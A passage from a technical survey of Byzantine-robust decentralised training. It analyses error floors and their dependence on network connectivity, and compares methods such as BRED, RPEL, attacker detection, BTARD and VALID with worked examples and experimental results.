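If all honest agents have the same data, ζ² and Z² are zero. Only the IOS bound then still has a floor, because Wu and colleagues analyse SGD without momentum. They note that momentum or variance reduction could remove the noise. Without momentum, some noise floor does exist, as the earlier coin-toss example showed for CS₊, but the floor in the IOS bound also includes the factor |H|.

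The other four methods all use momentum, but their assumptions about noise differ slightly. Yang and Ghaderi bound the noise of every stochastic gradient rather than its variance, which rules out even Gaussian noise.

### Is the factor 1/γ² real?

On sparse networks, the lower bounds that these papers cite, (f/n)ζ² and δ_max ζ², contain no γ, while the upper bounds contain 1/γ². The ClippedGossip paper has a section titled "Lower bound of optimization", but it reports an experiment that varies the attackers' weight and keeps γ fixed, so it cannot test how the error depends on γ.

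One factor of 1/γ is unavoidable, as an example with 102 groups of 10,000 agents shows. Each agent is linked with weight 1 to everyone in its own group and to one agent in every other group. All agents in a group have the same data. Attackers control two of the groups, so every honest agent has two Byzantine neighbours and b = 2. The pattern of disagreement that shrinks most slowly is constant within each group, as with the three cliques in the previous section, and μ₂ equals the number of honest groups, 100. The largest eigenvalue is about 10,000, so γ is about 0.01 and δ_max about 0.0002.

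The groups now play the role of 102 agents on a complete network, two of them Byzantine. The lower bound of Allouah and colleagues gives a squared gradient of at least ¼ · 2/98 · ζ², or about 0.005 ζ². For other numbers of groups, the same construction gives

¼ · b/(μ₂ − b) · ζ² ≥ ¼ · (δ_max/γ) · ζ².

A floor that depends only on δ_max, γ and ζ² must therefore be at least of order δ_max ζ²/γ. Two attackers, each linked to every honest agent, would be enough, because they could send the same messages by using a different name with each neighbour.

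The other factor of 1/γ comes from the analysis, at least for CS₊ with many rounds. Gaucher and colleagues bound the attackers' push in each round by the consensus distance D of the whole network. But under robust summation, the push on an agent is limited by how much its honest neighbours differ from it. On a sparse network, disagreement that lasts for many rounds is mostly between distant agents, while neighbours almost agree.

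To use this, let Q again be half the sum of w_ij‖x_i − x_j‖² over all ordered pairs of honest neighbours, and let S be the total squared distance of the honest models from their average. The proof of Theorem 3.3 contains two facts about a round with averaging step size η:

- S falls by at least η(1 − θ)Q.
- The average moves by at most η√(2ρbQ/|H|).

Since Q is at least μ₂S, √Q is at most Q/√(μ₂S). If S⁺ is the value of S after the round, the movement of the average is therefore at most a constant times (S − S⁺)/√S, which is at most 2(√S − √S⁺). Added up over all rounds, these differences telescope to 2√S at the start, and the total squared movement of the average is at most

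4θ/(1 − θ)² · D,

with D taken before the first round. The corresponding bound of Gaucher and colleagues is 4θ/(γ(1 − θ)²) · D. With the smaller value as λ and enough rounds to make α negligible, the MoNNA theorem gives a floor of order θζ²/(1 − θ)². For CS₊ with θ well below 1, this is of order δ_max ζ²/γ, the same as the lower bound.

In the network of 102 groups, θ is 0.08. With exact gradients, the published bound on the movement leads to a floor of about 38ζ², which gives no reason to cooperate. The sharper bound leads to a floor of about 0.38ζ², which is better than training alone. The lower bound of 0.005ζ² is still about 74 times smaller, but the ratio no longer grows as the network becomes sparser.

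The same calculation gives an error floor of 4θζ²/(1 − θ)² for a single round per gradient step, if the gradients are exact, the steps are small and the floor is for the average model. It also covers ClippedGossip with its theoretical radius, where θ = 8δ_max/γ, so the measure that He and colleagues use for how hard a network is, δ_max/γ², is too pessimistic.

As θ approaches 1, the limit of what CS₊ tolerates, the upper bound grows to infinity, while the lower bound from the groups approaches ζ²/12.

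## How fast training reaches the floor on sparse networks

On a sparse network, training can take a very long time to reach its error floor.

A decentralised method has linear speed-up if doubling the number of agents halves the number of steps to a given accuracy. In the attacker-free rate, this begins once the leading term, √(LF₀σ²/(nT)), exceeds all the others. The number of steps before that point is the transient complexity. For decentralised SGD it is the larger of

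LF₀n³ζ⁴/(γ⁴σ⁶) and LF₀n³/(γ²σ²),

where heterogeneity causes the first expression and gradient noise the second.

Li and colleagues (2026) put the transient complexity of existing Byzantine-robust methods based on decentralised SGD at γ⁻⁶, where γ is the gap. This order leaves out constants, n and the noise. A gap of 0.1 gives a million steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps per second. Halving the gap multiplies the time by 64, to about 74 days. The ring of 100 agents has a gap of about 0.0013, which gives 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, so in practice linear speed-up never begins.

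Wu and colleagues' bound on the consensus distance also leads to the sixth power. The bound grows like η²/γ³ if their contraction constant stays at a fixed fraction of the permitted maximum. In long runs η² falls like 1/T and the leading term falls like 1/√T, so the disagreement term is the larger one until T is of order γ⁻⁶. But one of the three factors of 1/γ comes from a loose step in their proof, and without it the order would be γ⁻⁴. He and colleagues' theorem for ClippedGossip also gives γ⁻⁴ for the delay that heterogeneity causes. The sixth power therefore applies to some of the older bounds, and the methods themselves may be faster.

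### Why different data slow training down

In the earlier ring of four honest agents, with losses ½(x − z_i)² and targets 12, 0, 0 and 0, the agents leave the best model, 3, even if they all start there and compute exact gradients. This happens because each agent's own gradient at 3 is not zero. With η = 0.1, the gradient step takes them to 3.9, 2.7, 2.7 and 2.7, and averaging then gives 3.1, 3.1, 2.7 and 3.1. They eventually settle at about 3.21, 3.08, 2.64 and 3.08, where averaging removes as much disagreement as the gradient steps create. *Removing Data Heterogeneity Influence Enhances Network Topology Dependence of Decentralized SGD* (Yuan, Alghunaim and Huang, 2021) describes the same effect for general losses.

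On a sparse network this disagreement is of order ηζ/γ. Its square adds an error that falls like 1/(γ²T) in long runs, which drops below the leading 1/√T term only after a delay of order γ⁻⁴ rounds. Noise also drives the models apart, but in a new direction each round, so its effects partly cancel and the delay is only of order γ⁻².

### Exact Diffusion

Exact Diffusion, also known as D², removes the constant push by remembering it. Let ψ_i be the result of agent i's previous gradient step. In each round, the agent computes

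ψ_i⁺ = x_i − ηg_i,

φ_i = ψ_i⁺ + (x_i − ψ_i),

x_i⁺ = Σ_j w̄_ij φ_j,

where the w̄_ij are the entries of W̄ = (I + W)/2. Leaving out the bracket in the second line gives decentralised SGD with the weights W̄. The bracket is the change that the rest of the previous round made to the agent's model after its gradient step.

In the ring, agent 1's gradient step again takes it from 3 to 3.9. If it also stepped to 3.9 in the previous round and ended that round at 3, the bracket is −0.9, so it sends 3. The other agents add 0.3 to 2.7 and also send 3, so all four stay at the optimum.

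There is another way to write the algorithm, which shows what attackers can do to it. Training on a network is a constrained problem: each agent has its own model, and linked agents must agree. A standard method for such problems gives every constraint a dual variable, a kind of price that rises for as long as the constraint is violated. With a vector q_i at each agent to hold these prices, Exact Diffusion becomes

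x(t+1) = W̄(x(t) − ηg(t)) − q(t),

q(t+1) = q(t) + (I − W̄)x(t+1).

q_i is a running total of the differences between agent i's model and its neighbourhood's average. It stops changing when the agents agree, and by then it exactly offsets the effect of their different data on their updates. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) shows that ClippedGossip is gradient descent on the dual problem with clipped gradients. The paper's guarantees cover only the averaging of fixed vectors.

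Yuan and colleagues prove that, without attackers, the correction shortens the transient stage from order n³/γ⁴ to n³/γ² for convex losses and, up to logarithmic factors, from n/γ² to n/γ for strongly convex ones. With 100 agents and γ = 0.1, the strongly convex bound falls from 10,000 steps to 1,000, ignoring constants. Running several averaging rounds per update, with correspondingly more gradients, shortens the stage further, to order n/γ for convex losses and 1/√γ for strongly convex ones.

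Non-convex losses took longer to analyse. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier bound of n³/γ⁶ for Exact Diffusion, which is worse than the bound for plain decentralised SGD. *A Unified and Refined Convergence Analysis for Non-Convex Decentralized Learning* (2021) obtains a bound of n/γ under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

### Why the correction accumulates attacks

The columns of W̄ sum to 1, so the additions to the running totals cancel over the network. The average of the q_i therefore stays at zero, and the average model moves only with the gradients. Attackers break this cancellation. A robust rule limits how much they can distort an agent's difference from its neighbours, but any remaining distortion enters the running total, and no later step removes it.

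Suppose attackers shift agent 1's running total in the ring by 0.4 in a single round and then stop. The average of the q_i is now 0.1 permanently, and the average model follows

x̄ ← x̄ − 0.1(x̄ − 3) − 0.1.

The agents settle at 2 instead of 3, even though the attack ended long ago. In plain decentralised SGD, a single disturbance would fade because each gradient step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 3. An attack that continues in every round is worse because the shifts add up.

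Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, find the same problem in gradient tracking. In this alternative to Exact Diffusion, agents exchange a second vector that estimates the average gradient. If s(t) is the error that attacks have caused in the average of these vectors and e(t) is the new shift in round t, then

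s(t+1) = s(t) + e(t).

As a remedy, they shrink every agent's tracking vector by a fraction c in each round. If no single shift exceeds e, the accumulated error stays below e(1 − c)/c, which is 99e for c = 0.01. A larger c reduces this error but weakens the correction for differences between agents' data. The analysis assumes that the average loss is strongly convex. It also uses a fixed clipping radius, so the shift that clipping allows attackers does not shrink as the honest agents come to agree.

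### BRED and BRED-M

Li and colleagues' method, BRED, keeps Exact Diffusion but combines robust aggregation with scaled dual ascent, in which the agents scale the steps of the dual variable to limit the accumulation. In the ring example, multiplying every addition to the running totals by 0.01 would reduce the permanent shift from 0.1 to 0.001, and the agents would settle at 2.99. However, the honest agents would also learn their corrections more slowly, over roughly a hundred rounds.

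Li and colleagues prove that BRED achieves linear speed-up, with a transient complexity of order γ⁻² when the Byzantine fraction δ is small. Exact Diffusion has the same dependence on the gap γ for convex losses without attackers. The attackers contribute a term of order δ²γ⁻⁶ to BRED's transient complexity. The variant with momentum, BRED-M, reduces this term to δ²γ⁻⁴.

Ignoring constants, the attackers' part is below γ⁻² when δ < γ² for BRED and when δ < γ for BRED-M. For γ = 0.1, these limits are 1% and 10%. If δ measures the weight of an agent's Byzantine neighbours, the BRED-M limit hardly matters, because no algorithm can guarantee agreement from connectivity alone once δ reaches about γ/2. The table uses δ = γ/4, the limit for CS₊, and leaves out all constants.

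| Order of the number of steps | γ = 0.1, δ = 2.5% | γ = 0.01, δ = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| γ⁻⁶ (earlier robust methods) | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| δ²γ⁻⁶ (attackers' part, BRED) | 625 | 6.25 million |
| δ²γ⁻⁴ (attackers' part, BRED-M) | 6 | 625 |
| γ⁻² (few attackers) | 100 | 10,000 |

The correction can shorten training but cannot remove the error floor, since the lower bound of order (f/n)ζ² holds for every algorithm.

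### How much of the delay comes before the floor

Transient complexity can exaggerate the benefit of a faster method, because training with attackers may reach its floor long before linear speed-up would begin. Suppose the floor is E = δζ²/γ, the order that the previous section's lower bound allows. In the attacker-free rate, the term with ζ falls to E after about LF₀ζ/(γE^(3/2)) steps. The last term, which remains even if a method removes ζ altogether, takes LF₀/(γE) steps. The ratio of the two is

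ζ/√E = √(γ/δ).

Removing heterogeneity from the vanishing part therefore speeds up training to the floor by at most this factor, if we ignore constants and the extra terms that attackers cause. For γ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the factor is about 3. It reaches 32 only when attackers are very rare, such as at δ = 0.01%.

With 100 agents, γ = 0.1, δ = 1% and LF₀ = σ = ζ = 1, the bound for decentralised SGD falls to its floor of 0.1 after about 320 steps. Linear speed-up would begin after 10¹⁰ steps, when the vanishing part of the bound is around a millionth. The floor is then about 100,000 times larger, so a faster decline makes no visible difference. Transient complexity matters more when the agents' data are similar, because the floor is then low.

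### Pulling models from random agents

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* avoids a fixed sparse network. In its method, RPEL, each agent takes a momentum step, requests the models of s other agents chosen at random each round, and combines them with its own using a robust rule designed for servers. Because the links change every round, information spreads quickly and no permanent bottleneck can form.

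Requesting models is safer than sending them unasked. If agents chose who receives their models, attackers could flood every honest agent in every round. When honest agents choose whose models to request, an attacker has influence only if one of them picks it.

How many attackers an agent picks is a matter of chance. Let b now be the number of attackers among the n agents, and let b̂ be a limit that no honest agent's count exceeds in any round, with probability at least p. The paper proves that a suitable b̂, with b̂/(s + 1) of order b/n, exists if

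s ≥ max{ 1/(½ − b/n)², 3n/b } · ln( 4T|H|/(1 − p) ) + 2,

with the product rounded up. The number of agents enters only through the logarithm, so for a fixed share of attackers the total number of messages per round grows like n log n instead of n². For 10% attackers, 1,000 rounds and p = 99%, the formula gives:

| Agents | Models each agent requests | Models sent per round | If everyone contacts everyone |
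|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 594 | 594,000 | 999,000 |
| 10,000 | 663 | 6.6 million | 100 million |
| 100,000 | 732 | 73 million | 10 billion |

The saving is small at 1,000 agents and large at 100,000. Because the formula is conservative, the paper simulates the random draws and picks the smallest number of requests per agent, s, for which attackers stay a minority in every sample. With 100 agents, 10 attackers and 200 rounds, s = 15 is enough. An agent then samples 1.5 attackers per round on average, but in the worst simulated draw, 7 of the 16 models it combined came from attackers.

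Unlikely draws matter because they add up over many rounds. In a network of 20 agents, 3 of them Byzantine, where each agent requests models from 6 others per round, an honest agent has only about a 2% chance of picking all three attackers in a given round. Over 2,000 rounds, this happens around 700 times across the network. Even then, the attackers supply only 3 of the 7 models the agent combines, which include its own. If a fourth agent were Byzantine, honest agents would combine 4 Byzantine models with 3 honest ones about 120 times during training.

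With probability at least p over the draws, the expected squared gradient norm, averaged over the run, is of order

√( (b̂ + 1)σ²/((s + 1)T) ) + (b̂ + 1)ζ²/(s + 1).

The bound does not contain the spectral gap. The penalty for communicating less enters through s instead, and with s fixed, adding agents does not speed up training in this bound. The floor also stays positive when b̂ = 0, which is a by-product of the MoNNA theorem, as it is for CS₊ with one round.

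This bound requires more than an honest majority. The proof gives α < 1 if κ + 1/ĥ < 1/6, where ĥ = s + 1 − b̂ and κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. No rule can have a κ below b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂), so attackers must make up less than an eighth of every sample. The simulation with 7 attackers among 16 models is far outside this range. So are the settings in the table, where the paper's tail bound allows samples with about 18% attackers. The convergence theorem therefore requires larger samples, or fewer attackers, than the sampling formula does.

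Random requests also assume that every agent can contact every other equally easily, which isn't true in a sensor network with short-range radios. Agents must also be able to draw uniformly from a list of participants. *GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which agents find their partners through a peer-sampling protocol, which attackers can target to spread their models more widely. Inventing identities has the same effect, because it raises the share of Byzantine agents in the samples while the honest agents still choose s and b̂ for the share they expected.

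## Assumptions under which the floor disappears

The lower bound of order (f/n)ζ² applies to algorithms that must also work when the agents with unusual data are honest. An algorithm can avoid the bound if an extra assumption rules out that case or if its guarantee is weaker.

The simplest assumption that removes the floor is that all honest agents have the same data. The floor that He and colleagues prove for ClippedGossip, δ_max ζ²/γ², is then zero. Their result covers non-convex losses, stochastic gradients and sparse networks. Two of the methods below also assume that honest agents draw data from the same distribution, so their main advantage over momentum is speed.

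### Finding the attackers and cutting them off

In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) have agents test their neighbours once, cut off those that fail, and then train with unprotected averaging. In their model, all honest agents draw samples from one distribution and each Byzantine agent draws from a different one. Before the test, agents run an existing robust method, such as IOS or ClippedGossip, until their models are close enough for their gradients to be comparable.

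Each agent has set aside some samples for the test. It splits them at random into two halves, computes the average gradient on each half, and sends both gradients to its neighbours. Agent i computes a robust mean m of the first-half gradients that it receives. Leaving out a scaling matrix, it then gives neighbour j the score

S_ij = (g_j⁽¹⁾ − m) · (g_j⁽²⁾ − m).

If j is honest, the two deviations are almost independent sampling noise, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If j is Byzantine, both deviations contain the same systematic difference, so the score is large and positive. Because the score is a single number, the test works without estimating the distribution of a gradient with perhaps 100,000 components.

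The symmetry also provides the threshold. The number of scores below −r estimates how many honest neighbours have scores above r. The agent takes the smallest r at which the estimated share of honest agents among those it would cut (the false discovery proportion) is at most a chosen level α. Suppose α = 0.2, five attackers score between 9 and 18, and ten honest neighbours score

−3.1, −2.2, −1.4, −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.8.

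Just above r = 2.2, one score lies below −r and six lie above r, so the estimate is 1/6. At any smaller r, the estimate exceeds 0.2. The agent therefore cuts all five attackers and the honest neighbour whose score is 2.8.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every attacker is cut and the false discovery proportion stays close to α or below it. The bound on the false discovery proportion needs many Byzantine neighbours. If there are few, the theorem instead limits the number of honest neighbours cut to 2(log n)³. For 150 agents, the size of the networks in their experiments, this limit is about 250, which is more than the number of agents and so gives no guarantee.

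The honest agents must also stay connected after the cuts. Zhang and colleagues prove that they do in random networks where every pair of agents has the same chance of a link. The proof requires agents to have more than 4(log n)³ neighbours on average, which is about 3,100 for n = 10,000 agents and 10,500 for a million. It does not cover rings and grids, where agents have far fewer neighbours.

One agent can cut a link that the other keeps, so the new mixing matrix may not be doubly stochastic. To correct for this, each agent uses extra messages to estimate its weight in the resulting average of losses, then divides its gradients by that weight. In the earlier chain of three agents with weights 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, the middle agent's step size becomes two thirds of the others'. Attackers could falsify the extra messages, so the correction is safe only once the attackers have been removed.

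If the agents have cut every attacker and the honest agents are still connected, then for K large enough

(1/K) Σ_k E‖∇f(x̃(k))‖² ≤ C/√(|H|K),

where x̃ is a weighted average of the honest models and C depends on the initial loss, the noise and the network. The bound has no floor, and doubling the number of honest agents halves the number of steps.

The floor this removes was already small. Honest agents' datasets differ only by chance, so with N samples per agent, ζ² is about σ₀²/N, where σ₀² is the variance of a single sample's gradient. Each agent in the image experiments has 400 samples, so ζ² is about 0.25% of σ₀².

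### An attacker that passes the test

The theorem assumes that each attacker's average gradient differs from the honest one by more than the sampling errors. An attacker in the usual threat model knows when the test takes place, so it can send honest gradients until the test is over. After that, nobody defends against it, and it can set its neighbours' models to whatever it likes, which is much worse than an error floor.

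An attacker may not even need to behave well to avoid detection. If it sends two gradients that deviate from the mean in opposite directions, its score is strongly negative, so it passes. That score also raises the estimated number of false discoveries, which raises the threshold for detecting other attackers. The model of Zhang and colleagues excludes this because its attackers compute both gradients from samples of one distribution.

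Their experiments suggest that a single missed attacker can ruin a run. On handwritten digits, with 15 attackers among 150 agents, the version that starts with IOS had an average detection rate of 99.9% under one type of attack. With 135 honest agents and five runs, this corresponds to one honest agent missing an attacker in one run. The reported accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 97.4% for a version that caught every attacker. The lower figure is roughly the average to expect if one run in five ended in random guessing.

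Zhang and colleagues leave open whether several rounds of testing could handle attackers that change their behaviour, as well as the case of honest agents with different data. For example, an honest hospital with unusual patients would fail the test because both of its gradients deviate in the same direction. The remaining hospitals would then converge exactly, but to a stationary point of the wrong objective.

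### Recomputing each other's gradients

If all agents can access all the training data, they can check one another throughout training. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use this for volunteers who pool their computers to train a model on public data. Their protocol, BTARD, works as follows:

1. A public random seed determines each agent's batch, so anyone can recompute its gradient.
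2. Each agent broadcasts a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that commits it to that gradient.
3. The agents combine the gradients with a clipping rule, which limits the damage from a single step.
4. They jointly generate a random number that selects a few validators and the agents to be checked. Each validator recomputes one agent's gradient instead of contributing its own.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone recomputes the gradient and bans whichever of the two was lying.

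The agents draw the random number only after committing to their gradients, so an attacker cannot know which steps are safe to attack. It can attack only a limited number of times before an honest validator catches it. In the experiments, 7 of the 16 agents were Byzantine, and these seven behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps. With one validator per step, a simple calculation gives about 40 steps to catch all seven, but it usually took up to 150. Waiting 10,000 steps before attacking made no significant difference.

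For non-convex losses, Gorbunov and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to bring the expected squared gradient norm down to ε is of order

LF₀/ε + LF₀σ²/(nε²) + n²δσ²/(vε),

where δ is the share of attackers and v the number of validators. Only the last term comes from the attackers, and for small ε the second term outweighs it. With 100 agents, 5 attackers and 10 validators, this happens once ε is below about 0.0002 LF₀, ignoring constants. Momentum on identical data also has no floor, but its leading term grows with the number of attackers and would be six times larger here.

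Farhadkhani and colleagues attribute the lack of overhead to a weaker adversary, since public data let agents check one another. They also note that the theory covers only shares of attackers below one tenth, far below those in the experiments. BTARD requires that every agent can reach every other, so it does not cover sparse networks. Hashes also match only if two computers produce exactly the same gradient.

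### Losses that share a minimiser

Agents with different private data can sometimes reach arbitrary accuracy because they may still agree on the best model, although Gorbunov and colleagues treat shared data as necessary. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, use a condition called 2f-redundancy: any n − 2f honest agents, taken together, have the same minimisers as all the honest agents. According to *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), an algorithm can find the exact minimum despite f attackers if and only if this condition holds.

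For example, suppose ten sensors locate an object on a plane, and each measures the object's position along a different direction. Each measurement fits every point on a line. If the measurements are exact, all these lines cross at the object. Any two honest sensors then determine its position, so the network is 2f-redundant when n − 2f is at least 2, which allows up to four attackers.

In the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, an agent discards the f models farthest from its own, moves towards the others, and then goes to the nearest minimiser of its own loss. The distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per round, without a floor, if

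f/(n − f) < (√(1 + μ/L) − 1)².

μ is the strong convexity constant of the average honest loss. Since μ is at most L, the theorem always requires attackers to make up less than 15% of the agents. For sensors with evenly spread directions, μ/L is about ½, and the theorem requires about 20 honest agents per attacker. The theorem therefore does not cover even one attacker among the ten sensors, although redundancy would in principle allow four.

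The result requires convex losses, exact knowledge of each agent's own minimisers and a complete network. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent* (2021) replaces the search for minimisers with gradient steps but still requires a complete network. Slight measurement noise is also a problem because it stops the sensors' lines from meeting at one point, and different groups of sensors then yield different estimates. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance* therefore requires only a solution within a tolerance ε.

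### Models that can fit everyone's data

An over-parameterised model, which has enough parameters to fit every training example, also lets the honest agents agree, because all their gradients are zero at a perfect fit. In their work on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the mean squared spread of the honest gradients is at most B²‖∇f(x)‖², which is (G, B)-dissimilarity with G = 0. Under this assumption, the floor disappears if there is a server and B is small enough, even for non-convex losses and stochastic gradients.

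The earlier network of ten honest agents and one attacker shows why. Let five honest agents have the loss x² and the other five a constant loss. The average loss is x²/2, with gradient x, and B = 1. After a gradient step from a common x > 0, the two groups are 2ηx apart. The attacker can send each agent a model 2ηx above its own without CS₊ clipping it, which gives

x ← x − η(x − 0.2x) = (1 − 0.8η)x.

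When the groups had different minimisers, the same attack kept the agents at −0.2. Here the attack weakens as x approaches 0, so training takes about 25% longer but still reaches 0.

The assumption is stronger than requiring a perfect fit at the end of training, because it must hold at every x. The gradients of all honest agents must therefore vanish at every stationary point of f, including saddles. The assumption fails if two agents hold the same image with different labels, because no model fits both.

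G = 0 does not remove the floor when there are too many attackers, as in the earlier example of 21 agents in three groups. That example isn't 2f-redundant, since every point minimises the constant loss of seven of its agents. The heuristic floor for sparse networks from the section on heterogeneity is also zero when G = 0, but it is unproved.

### Raising an alarm instead

*VALID* (Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues, 2024) uses a different guarantee, which depends on whether attackers are present. Without attackers, the agents must reach the exact minimum as fast as in ordinary decentralised SGD. With attackers, each honest agent must either end up close to an admissible model or raise an alarm. An admissible model is one that would be the correct answer if the attackers were honest agents with permissible data.

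The agents first train with plain averaging, sending their gradients along with their models. After the last step, they check two things:

- Each agent's messages must be consistent. It must have sent the same model to all its neighbours, and that model must follow from the messages it received. Hashes with secret keys keep the agents from having to exchange their full records.
- The final gradients of all agents must add up to about zero, and their mean squared norm must be at most a known limit ζ_*². This limits heterogeneity only at the minimum.

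If either check fails, the alarm spreads through the network.

The definition of admissible models shows how much damage a silent attack can do. Let s be the length of the sum of the honest gradients at an admissible model. The attackers' invented gradients must add up to the opposite vector. The squared norms therefore total at least s²/(n − f) for the honest agents and s²/f for the attackers, and together they may not exceed nζ_*². This gives

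‖∇f(x)‖² = s²/(n − f)² ≤ f/(n − f) · ζ_*².

With 5 attackers among 100 agents, this is about 0.053 ζ_*², the same order as the usual floor. Bakshi and colleagues prove that no protocol with this guarantee can do better. Under a condition on the possible data, attackers can steer the honest agents to any admissible model without triggering an alarm.

The floor therefore disappears only when there is no attack, which is still an improvement on robust averaging. In the earlier example with targets 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 and no attacker, agents using CS₊ settled at about 4.13, whereas VALID would reach the correct value, 5.

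VALID requires the honest network to be connected, but it sets no minimum for γ, because agents that cannot agree may raise an alarm. Its main drawback is that a single attacker can trigger an alarm in every run, and the agents find out only after the last training step. Bakshi and colleagues suggest switching to a robust algorithm at that point. The second check also requires a list of all participants, which He and colleagues consider unrealistic on general networks. The proofs assume strong convexity, so they do not cover neural networks.

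None of these results removes the floor for non-convex training on a sparse network whose honest agents have different data:

| Way out | Non-convex losses | Stochastic gradients | Sparse networks | Different honest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical data and momentum, He and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Identification, Zhang and colleagues | yes | yes | only random networks with many links | no |
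| Recomputed gradients, Gorbunov and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Redundancy, Gupta and colleagues | no | no | no | yes, with a shared minimiser |
| Over-parameterisation, Karimireddy and colleagues | yes | yes | no, server only | yes, if the gradients vanish together |
| Alarm, Bakshi and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes, but no floor only without attackers |

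## What experiments show about the bounds

Experiments can test an error bound only in part. Training under a particular attack shows that the worst-case error is at least as large as the error observed, but it cannot confirm an upper bound, because a stronger attack may exist. Experiments are more informative when they vary one quantity, such as the batch size or the number of links between agents, and measure whether the error changes as the bound predicts.

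### Noise and heterogeneity, one at a time

Ruan and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with a server and 17 workers. They controlled the gradient noise through the batch size, 1 or 64 images, and the heterogeneity through a Dirichlet distribution that decides how many images of each digit a worker receives. A low Dirichlet parameter gives the workers very different mixtures of digits. The baseline was plain averaging over the honest workers, and the comparison covered four robust rules: Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. Without any attackers, the results were:

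- With very different data and large batches, momentum made almost no difference. The robust rules stayed behind the baseline with and without it.
- With similar data and a batch size of 1, the robust rules did much worse than the baseline without momentum and about as well with it.

This is the pattern in the theorems, where momentum removes σ² from the error floor and leaves the heterogeneity term.

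The gap without attackers comes from the protection itself, as in the earlier example with targets 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11. If all 17 workers are honest but 13 send one vector and four send another, a rule that protects against four attackers has to return the first vector. Its squared error is 4/13, or about 31%, of the mean squared spread of all the vectors.

Ruan and colleagues then made four of the workers Byzantine, with very different data across workers and a batch size of 1. The attackers either trained on wrong labels, reversed the sign of their updates, or shifted them by a small multiple of the honest workers' standard deviation (the A Little Is Enough, or ALIE, attack). Momentum reduced the error under each attack, but a gap to the baseline remained. A larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave the same result.

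Another experiment varied the constant B from (G, B)-dissimilarity in a one-dimensional problem with only honest workers. An artificial aggregation rule introduced a squared error of exactly κ times the spread of its inputs. The final error grew with B², and a larger κ narrowed the range of B² that training could handle. The theorem's condition κB² < 1 limits B² to less than 20, 10 and 5 for the three tested values of κ, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

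### MoNNA with 3 attackers among 16 agents

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested MoNNA on CIFAR-10 with 16 agents that could all reach one another. Three agents were Byzantine, and their messages always arrived first. The attacks were the three above and Fall of Empires, in which attackers send a negative multiple of the honest average. Over five random seeds, MoNNA almost matched the accuracy of ordinary training without attackers.

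The theorem for a single round of averaging does not cover this test, because it requires 33 agents to tolerate three attackers and the test had 16. At that size, its bound on α is about 2.3, so it does not rule out disagreement growing in every round. The good result suggests that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary, at least against these attacks.

ClippedGossip did about as well as MoNNA when attackers used wrong labels, but its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, under the Fall of Empires and sign reversal attacks. The two methods differed in momentum as well as in averaging rule. ClippedGossip used 0.9 and MoNNA used 0.99, and the higher value leaves about ten times less noise variance in the updates. According to Gaucher and colleagues, ClippedGossip also used a fixed clipping radius, which their condition for robust summation excludes.

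BRIDGE and LEARN, two older methods without momentum, stayed near 10% under all four attacks, although LEARN computed 20 times as many gradients. Their original papers tested BRIDGE only against attackers that send random vectors, and LEARN without any attack.

### Two groups with different digits

The MoNNA test gives no information about the spectral gap because every agent could communicate directly with every other. Experiments by He and colleagues used sparse networks, starting with two cliques of ten honest agents joined by a single link, with no attackers. One clique had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9.

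The average of the first clique's models reached only about 50% accuracy with the geometric median, the trimmed mean and Mozi, a rule that screens neighbours by distance and by their loss on the agent's own data. Roughly half of the test images show digits from 0 to 4, so the clique would reach about 50% without any contact with the other clique. ClippedGossip matched plain averaging.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, bucketing in pairs, averages the single message from the other clique with an ordinary one. This lifted the trimmed mean above 50%, improved the geometric median by one percentage point and left Mozi almost unchanged. The second was the extra link between the cliques, which nearly doubles γ. With the link alone, ClippedGossip and plain averaging learned faster, but the other three rules stayed at 50%. All rules passed 50% only with both remedies.

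The extra link would cut an error floor of order δ_max ζ²/γ² by a factor of 3.4, and one of order δ_max ζ²/γ by a factor of 1.9. Both floors are zero without attackers, so this experiment shows the effect of γ on speed but cannot be used to distinguish between them. It also gives little evidence about the protection ClippedGossip offers, since the clipping radius in these runs was fixed at 1, and the rule is the same as plain averaging if neighbouring models never differ by more than that.

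### Dissensus and the ratio δ_max/γ²

To attack a sparse network, He and colleagues designed Dissensus. Let P_i = Σ_k w_ik(x_k − x_i) be the movement that honest neighbours would cause at agent i under plain averaging. The attackers, whose total weight at agent i is δ_i, send it the model

x_i − (ε/δ_i) P_i.

Their contribution to the average is then −εP_i. With ε = 1 the agent does not move, as if it had no neighbours, and with ε above 1 it moves away from them. The message can be close to the agent's own model, so it is hard to recognise. If every honest agent receives this attack with the same ε, the pushes add up to zero over the network. Under plain averaging, Dissensus therefore creates disagreement but doesn't move the honest average. λ measures movement of the honest average, and an error floor requires it.

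He et al. used the Dissensus attack to test how error depends on the ratio δ_max/γ². Two of the four honest agents held the number 0 and two held 200, and an attacker was linked to each of the two middle agents. They varied γ and δ_max by adjusting the link weights. The final error of ClippedGossip rose almost linearly with δ_max/γ², while neither δ_max nor 1/γ² alone explained it. The median and the trimmed mean had large errors throughout.

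This result is weaker support for the factor 1/γ² in the error floor than it seems:

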